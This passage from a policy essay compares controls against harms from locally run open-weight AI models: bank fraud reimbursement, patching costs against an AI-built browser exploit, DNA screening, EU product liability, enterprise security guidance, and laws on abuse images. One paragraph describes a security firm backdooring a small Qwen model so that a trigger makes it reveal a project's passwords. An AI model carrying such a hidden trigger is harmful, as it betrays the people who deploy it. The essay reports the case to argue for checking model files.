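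Bank checks work less well when criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves. British victims lost about £450 million this way in 2024. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most individual victims, up to £85,000 each, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. Cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. The rule gives both banks a reason to look harder for fraud, though it hasn't yet clearly reduced the amount stolen.

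Companies can lose much more in a single transfer. In 2024 the FBI's team for recovering stolen transfers froze about $560 million of the roughly $850 million in the cases it handled. Speed matters because criminals move the money through several accounts. When Ubiquiti disclosed the 2015 fraud, it had recovered only $8.1 million of the $46.7 million it lost.

Social networks can also act before anyone pays. WhatsApp, for example, closed more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025. But social networks have weaker incentives to do so than British banks. Reuters reported in November 2025 that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had estimated internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Requiring platforms to share the cost of reimbursement would give them a stronger reason to check advertisers.

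### When defence costs more than attack

The main objection to adaptation is that defenders may have to spend far more than attackers. Anthropic's test with GLM-5.3-Flash produced a working browser exploit for $20.40. Suppose a hospital has to update 2,000 devices by hand, and each takes half an hour of a technician's time at $40 an hour. The updates would cost $40,000, almost 2,000 times as much as the exploit. The attacker can reuse the exploit against other hospitals, which would have to pay for their own updates.

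The ratio overstates the attacker's advantage, because the $20.40 leaves out the cost of breaking into the network, avoiding detection and collecting a ransom. The software's maker also writes a fix only once for all its customers. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides invest more in contests of this kind, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. If both sides search the same program thoroughly enough, the defenders will eventually find nearly every flaw that an attacker could. This helps the maker of a well-maintained browser much more than a hospital with old scanners.

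The cost also depends on where the defence acts. Screening DNA orders is cheap compared with vaccinating a population, because relatively few companies make the DNA. Bernardi and colleagues' argument is strongest where an attacker has to go through a few businesses that can afford to check every customer. Where millions of people have to protect themselves, those least able to pay would be left out of adaptation without public money.

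### Who answers for a locally run model

Criminal law also covers misuse of local models, but it usually takes effect after the harm, and it is a weak deterrent when offenders live in countries that won't extradite them. Police can intervene earlier in biological weapons cases if they learn of the preparations, because US law makes it a crime to develop or possess such weapons, with sentences up to life in prison.

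Businesses that deploy models can face civil liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim compensation for defective software without proving that the maker was careless. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a company that sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies it counts as its manufacturer. A company that builds a medical app on an open-weight model could therefore be liable if the app injures a patient, even if another company trained the model. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied non-commercially and don't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to a scam.

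In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, on what an organisation must supply itself when it runs open weights. The organisation should first check the cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. It should then filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict who can use it, limit their request rate, and have people oversee it. It also has to watch for new vulnerabilities and keep its filters up to date, because a developer may take a long time to retrain a model. A hosted provider would do much of this for its customers.

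Checking the file matters because testing can miss a hidden instruction. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to alter a small Qwen model so that it revealed a project's passwords in response to a particular trigger. A signature would reveal that someone had changed the model after publication, but it can't show that the original developer was honest. The guidance helps careful companies and gives courts and insurers something to compare careless ones against, but it has no effect on criminals, who want the safeguards gone.

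### Four harms compared

The table shows which control does most against each harm when the model is local.

| Harm | Most useful control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Fast, preferably automatic, updates | Devices that nobody updates, and flaws that attackers find first |
| Biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Suppliers that don't screen, machines already sold, and methods that need no custom DNA |
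| Fraud | Bank checks and frozen payments | Payments that victims insist on making, and money moved abroad quickly |
| Abuse images | Detection when someone shares an image, followed by prosecution | Images that the maker never shares |

Gaps in controls are most dangerous for biological weapons, because one successful attack could cause more harm than all the frauds that banks miss. An attacker still has to obtain material and do laboratory work, and other people may notice either.

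These controls cover abuse images least. Someone who makes them at home needs no supplier, doesn't have to break into anything and may never pay anyone. Fingerprint matching misses newly generated images. Classifiers can flag them once somebody uploads them, but they make more mistakes. Britain has responded by criminalising steps that come before sharing. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it. A bill introduced in February 2025 set out a penalty of up to five years in prison for possessing an AI tool designed to make child-abuse images. Such laws apply to models on private machines, but the police still need a reason to search those machines.
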